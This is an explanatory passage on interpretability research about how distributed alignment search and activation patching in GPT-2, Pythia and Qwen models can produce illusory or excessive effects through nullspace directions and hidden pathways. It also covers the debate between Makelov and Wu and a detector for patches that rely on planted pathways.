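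The direction a search finds depends on its objective. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the desired answer, so it tends to favor directions with an excessive effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, starting with the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as changing the input. Some single direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, using a squared error with the effect of changing the input as its target, and started from the same initial directions. The median result was 3% away from the target.

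A search is expected to hit the target it was given, but the same network allowed both results, so the size of a learned effect is weak evidence of what the network does by itself. Testing on new examples doesn't fix this. On held-out prompts in one benchmark, cross-entropy DAS still had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible.

At earlier points in the residual stream, in six smaller models, patching the direction found by DAS with a cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When DAS was instead trained with a squared-error loss to match the whole activation's effect at each location, the effects were close to that target. A direction can also exceed the whole activation without any training. Outside the name-completion tasks, the direction halfway between the average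 difference between two classes of input and the average gradient had 2.11 times the summed effect of the whole activation, although the average difference alone had 0.88 times and the average gradient alone had 0.93 times.

Much of the excess inside these models came through attention. A learned direction can make a later token position attend to a location that it normally attends to very little. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-activation patching kept 90% of its effect. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. But these were patches to the residual stream, so the problem can occur there too. The stream at a single token position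 is a bottleneck only for that position, and the rest of the network can respond to a patch there in ways that it does not on normal inputs.

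## Experiments: patching in trained language models

To look for the illusion in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues needed a task whose mechanism researchers already understood. They chose indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of these sentences right.

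### How GPT-2 Small picks the name

Wang and colleagues (2023) had identified the attention heads mainly responsible for this behavior. After earlier heads detect the repeated name, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. This signal steers the model away from the repeated name, and mostly encodes whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. In later layers, heads called name movers read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

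The signal has two values, so a single direction could carry it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, and Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The theory therefore predicts an illusory direction there.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search this layer's activations at the last token for a direction that carries the position signal. They tested it on pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. The right answer to both is Mary, but a patch that changes only the position signal should make the name movers attend to the wrong name, so the model should answer John. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training.

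### The effect of the learned directions

The patching score from the first section divides by the gap between the two prompts' results. Here both prompts have the same answer, so that gap is close to zero. Makelov and colleagues instead used the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (patched logit difference) / (normal logit difference)

The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. An FLDD of 0% means that the patch left the average difference unchanged, and 100% means that it reduced the difference to zero. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, and below 0%, the patch has increased the right name's lead. The experiments also measured IIA, which for this task is how often the patch flipped the answer.

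| Patched | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the direction's nullspace part, which can't affect the output, eliminated most of the effect. The nullspace and rowspace parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal weights that the theory predicts for the strongest illusory direction. The MLP layer's output normally differed only weakly between the two name orders along the direction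 that the name movers read, but it differed strongly after the patch.

A larger, 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations had the same problem. Patching it gave an FLDD of 62%. The FLDD fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched the space spanned by all the parts. With this patch, differences along the nullspace can no longer change the activation along the rowspace.

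The random-weight test from the previous section used this layer. Makelov and colleagues built a copy of it with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size, and ran DAS on the copy's activations. They left the real layer in place, because replacing it might have made the model produce nonsense, and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random copy. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the trained layer.

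In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the nullspace part of the learned direction left nearly all of its effect intact. The test is looser there, because later components together read every part of the stream. Makelov and colleagues defined the "rowspace" as only the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads read, so the other dimensions can still affect the output through other heads.

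Two further checks, neither of which relies on the model's final answer, make the stream direction more convincing. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that wrote to it differently for the two name orders were also the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal. The size of the effect is less informative, because patching the learned direction moved the output more than patching the whole stream did, an excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz later found to be common with DAS.

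### Whether 4% is a failure or a false positive

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations, but they interpreted the 4% differently. DAS routinely scores far higher in their own work, for example around 85% on a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, so they took 4% to mean that DAS had failed to find any relevant structure. On this reading, DAS gave the right result, because the MLP layer has no role in the task.

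They also objected to the logit metric, FLDD, because it can approach 100% without any answer changing. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.

GPT-2 Small starts with a strong preference for the right name. Its average logit difference is about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 over the wrong name. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The model usually still prefers the right name, but this is a substantial change for one direction in one layer.

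Makelov and colleagues had defended the metric on similar grounds. Four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer. Three components that each removed half of the preference would together flip the answer easily.

The reply supports this defence with DAS results for the attention heads of layer 8. When Wu and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, each had an IIA of about 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had found to carry the signal. Those two together had an IIA below 20%, while the layer's whole attention output reached about 48%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the heads carry the signal jointly. If so, an IIA near zero doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, and the result of patching the whole MLP layer is better evidence against that layer's relevance.

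Whether the MLP direction counts as an illusion therefore depends on the researcher's test. A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the direction, but one who looked for large shifts in the logits, as many circuit studies do, could easily have concluded that the layer helps transmit the names' positions.

### Changing which fact a model recalls

In the second experiment, the patches did flip answers. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations such as where a landmark is, that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. For each pair and each MLP layer, they used DAS to find one direction such that patching along it would make the model give one subject's answer for the other, for example "Paris" for the Colosseum. They patched at the last token of the subject's name.

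These patches often changed the answer. Patching only the rowspace part removed the effect, and patching the whole MLP layer changed the answer very little. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part of the direction, as the theory predicts.

Wu and colleagues objected that the search used one pair for both training and testing. A direction found this way might only implement the rule "return the other prompt's answer", and many directions could do that without representing where landmarks are. They expected such a direction to fail on other facts. They argued that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done for the names.

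This is a serious objection to using the result against DAS. The name experiment tested generalization, but patching rarely flipped an answer. Patching did flip answers in the fact experiment, which didn't test whether the direction generalized. Neither experiment shows that a direction in an unused MLP layer can pass the standard test of high IIA on new examples.

Makelov and colleagues published a shorter version at ICLR 2024 with an additional author, Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the DAS paper and the reply. They kept both experiments and the word "illusion", but added in the introduction that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. In a check reported in the longer version, directions trained on sentences with only two names did much better on those sentences than on the full range of names. But in layers away from layer 8, even overfitting produced only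 modest effects.

### Editing a fact in a layer that does not store it

The single-pair design is better suited to studying knowledge editing, where people often want to change one fact. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method that makes a small permanent edit to one MLP layer's output matrix to change a fact the model recalls, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits also work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

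Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that a successful patch can be turned into an edit. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along v changes the layer's output by the vector

a = (v·act_A − v·act_B) W_out v

A rank-one edit replaces W_out with W_out + abᵀ, where b assigns a weight to each neuron. For any activation act, this adds (b·act) a to the output. If b·act_B = 1, the edited layer produces the same output on prompt B as the patch. Many vectors b satisfy this condition, and ROME's criterion selects the one that disturbs other outputs least. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but in GPT-2 XL this made a negligible difference to the results.

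They also did the reverse, closely approximating ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the nullspace part of that direction, the new answer gained almost no probability.

An MLP layer that is merely on the path can therefore contain a direction that supports a successful edit. The edit isn't illusory, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

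### Harmless and pernicious departures from normal activations

The illusory patch is one of many interventions that create activations the model would not produce by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (November 2025), Satchel Grant and three coauthors found such activations with DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

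They call a departure harmless if it does not affect the later computation, for example because it lies in a nullspace. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of that kind but affects the output after the intervention.

Their example is a small network with three hidden units, which answers "A" if any unit is active. Normal A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no normal input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes changes the network's answer to "A" for both of its B inputs. The change happens through the first unit for one input, as it might for a normal A input, but only through the third unit for the other. The answers alone wouldn't show that the patch had worked in two different ways.

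Whether a departure from normal activations is harmful depends on the researcher's claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, but not if the claim is that the network normally uses that direction. Grant and coauthors proposed an extra training objective that keeps patched activations closer to normal ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model it did this without lowering the IIA. But the objective reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and they had no general method for telling the two apart.

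### Planting pathways to find out which patches use them

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which patches succeed through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding such pathways to four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit responds only when the activation along some direction exceeds its maximum over all the benchmark's prompts. The pathways are therefore inactive on those prompts and don't change the model's answers. After a patch, switching the pathways off shows how much of the result depended on them.

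One task was to choose "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that". The other tested subject–verb agreement, with a choice of "is" or "are" after text such as "The keys near the cabinet". Three kinds of planted pathway were visible in single units because they switched on silent units or pushed existing neurons outside their normal range. A fourth kind spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

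When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the visible kinds of planted pathway, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share of such successes was 0.2–7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS seems to use a hidden pathway when it is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism. With the pathways that stayed within normal ranges, the share on the gender task was 6–25%.

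In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers helped by cutting the share of successes on the gender task that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Measuring how far a patched activation was from normal ones did little to distinguish genuine successes from patches that succeeded through planted pathways. On the gender task, the planted-pathway patches tended to be closer to a normal activation. Liu and Chen therefore built a detector that reruns the patched model while holding each MLP neuron in later layers within its normal range for the answer the patch produces. The detector flags the patch if the model's preference for that answer shrinks by more than the model's typical margin.

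They then applied the detector to the models without planted pathways. It flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches for any standard method, including DAS, in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

The result was different for a restricted form of DAS, which must avoid both the direction that ordinary DAS found and the directions in which activations vary most, so it can succeed only by using other directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement (49 of 154 when the search avoided one high-variance direction, and 47 of 155 when it avoided four). In Pythia-6.9B, it flagged none of 2,232 successes, which suggests that the real signal there extends beyond the excluded directions. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases only candidates, because nothing in an unmodified model confirms the mechanism and later layers may react to the detector's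 own changes. The 30% figure also does not estimate the rate for ordinary DAS, which can use the model's main signal.

The low rates for standard methods also have limits. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the successes that depended on visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on pathways within normal ranges. The detector also examines only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways through attention or at other positions. In the two largest models, it checked only every second MLP layer.

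The detector may also miss the 2023 illusion. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, whereas the illusory directions in GPT-2 lie inside MLP layers. Patching the layer-8 direction makes the MLP layer write a vector much like the model's real position signal. Later neurons could respond to that vector within their normal ranges, in which case the detector would flag nothing.
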